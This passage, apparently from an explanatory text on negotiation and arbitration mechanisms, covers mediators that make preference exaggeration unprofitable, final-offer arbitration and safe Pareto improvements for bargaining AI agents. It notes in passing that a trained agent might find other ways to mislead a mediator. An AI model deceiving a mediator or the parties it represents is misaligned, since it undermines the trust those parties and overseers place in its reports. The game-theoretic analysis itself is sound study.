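| Exaggerates, against a truthful agent | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Truthful, against an exaggerator | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Exaggerates, against an exaggerator | 0.81 | 0.79 |

With the limit, an agent does better by being truthful, whichever type of agent it faces. The limit makes overrides scarce, like the marks in the ten-issue example, and an exaggerator wastes them on changes that matter little to it. The same was true of agents that exaggerated at random or only near the end.

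In these simulations, the mediator removes the gain from exaggerating. But the exaggerators misstated only the strength of their preferences, not whether they preferred a change. A trained agent might find another way to mislead the mediator, and Klein and colleagues had no proof that honest voting is always best. The contracts were also fairly easy to improve because clauses interacted only in pairs.

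Both sides also have to trust a mediator that may ignore their votes. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) describes a version without a mediator. The agents take turns proposing changes, and if one opposes a change, a dice roll that both can see determines whether it is accepted. An agent whose change is accepted over the other's objection must hand over a token, and each starts with only two. This version also achieved about 99% of the maximum joint payoff. It took about 200 exchanges, whereas each mediated run used 2,500 proposals.

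### Choosing between final offers

An arbitrator can also impose a settlement when talks fail. If both sides expect the arbitrator to split the difference, each has a reason to make an extreme demand, as in the double auction. In *final-offer arbitration*, which Major League Baseball uses for salary disputes, each side submits one offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two without changing it. This removes the incentive to make extreme demands.

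Suppose the arbitrator will pick the offer closer to the price that seems fair, and both sides think this price is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 60 and the buyer offers 40, so each wins half the time and the average price is 50. If the seller asks for 70 instead, her chance of winning drops to a quarter and the average price falls to 47.50. Announcing the higher demand in advance doesn't help her, because the buyer's best offer is still 40.

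The rule therefore removes the gain from extreme demands in this example, but only because both sides have a good idea of what the arbitrator will think fair. If the fair price could be anywhere between 0 and 100, their best offers would be 0 and 100. The arbitrator's decision must also be binding. A seller with a true limit of 55 may have to sell at 40. If she can refuse the decision, she can profit from a reputation for refusing.

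Final-offer arbitration also works better for a single price than for a contract with many terms. In the earlier contract example, the best package included fast delivery and a warranty and produced a total gain of 50. If the buyer's final offer includes all three optional terms and the supplier's includes only the warranty, the arbitrator can choose only between total gains of 45 and 30. Letting the arbitrator decide each term separately would avoid this restriction, but the chosen terms could work badly together.

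In theory, the risk of losing should encourage the parties to settle before the arbitrator decides, but Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2004) note that earlier empirical studies often found impasses. In their laboratory experiments, an amended version of final-offer arbitration did better than the standard one.

### Making a clash less costly

Oesterheld and Conitzer take the agents' way of bargaining as given and try to make its worst results less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off than under the original instructions, however the agents would have played, so the principals don't have to predict which agent would have conceded.

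Suppose two companies are dividing 100. Each company's agent can demand 70 or settle for less. If both settle, each company gets 50. If only one demands 70, its company gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both demand 70, a lawsuit uses up the entire 100. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each demands 70 with 40% probability, and each company gets 42 on average.

The companies could agree to replace the lawsuit with a quick procedure that gives each of them 40. But if the agents take this into account, both will always demand 70, because doing so gets 70 instead of 50 if the other agent doesn't demand 70, and 40 instead of 30 if it does. Each company then gets 40, less than the earlier average of 42. To avoid this, both companies can tell their agents to bargain as if a clash still led to the lawsuit. The agents then clash as often as before, in 16% of cases, but each clash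 leaves each company with 40 instead of nothing, which raises the average to 48.4. Each company needs some way to check that the other has given its agent the same instruction, such as a conditional commitment that both can verify.

The arrangement does not remove the gain from stubbornness. If one agent is known to always demand 70, the other still gives in, because it bargains as if the alternative were a lawsuit. The stubborn agent's company gets 70, as it would have without the agreement.

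Selection may even turn a safe improvement into a loss, because it acts on what the companies receive. An agent that always demands now earns 70 against one that always settles and 40 against another that always demands, while an agent that always settles earns 50 and 30 against the same opponents. Agents that always demand will spread until every negotiation ends in a clash and every company gets 40. Without the cheaper procedure, selection would have stopped when 40% of agents demanded, leaving each company with 42 on average. A developer could prevent this by scoring agents in training as if every clash had ended in a lawsuit, but users who compare what their agents actually earn would still favour the ones that always demand.
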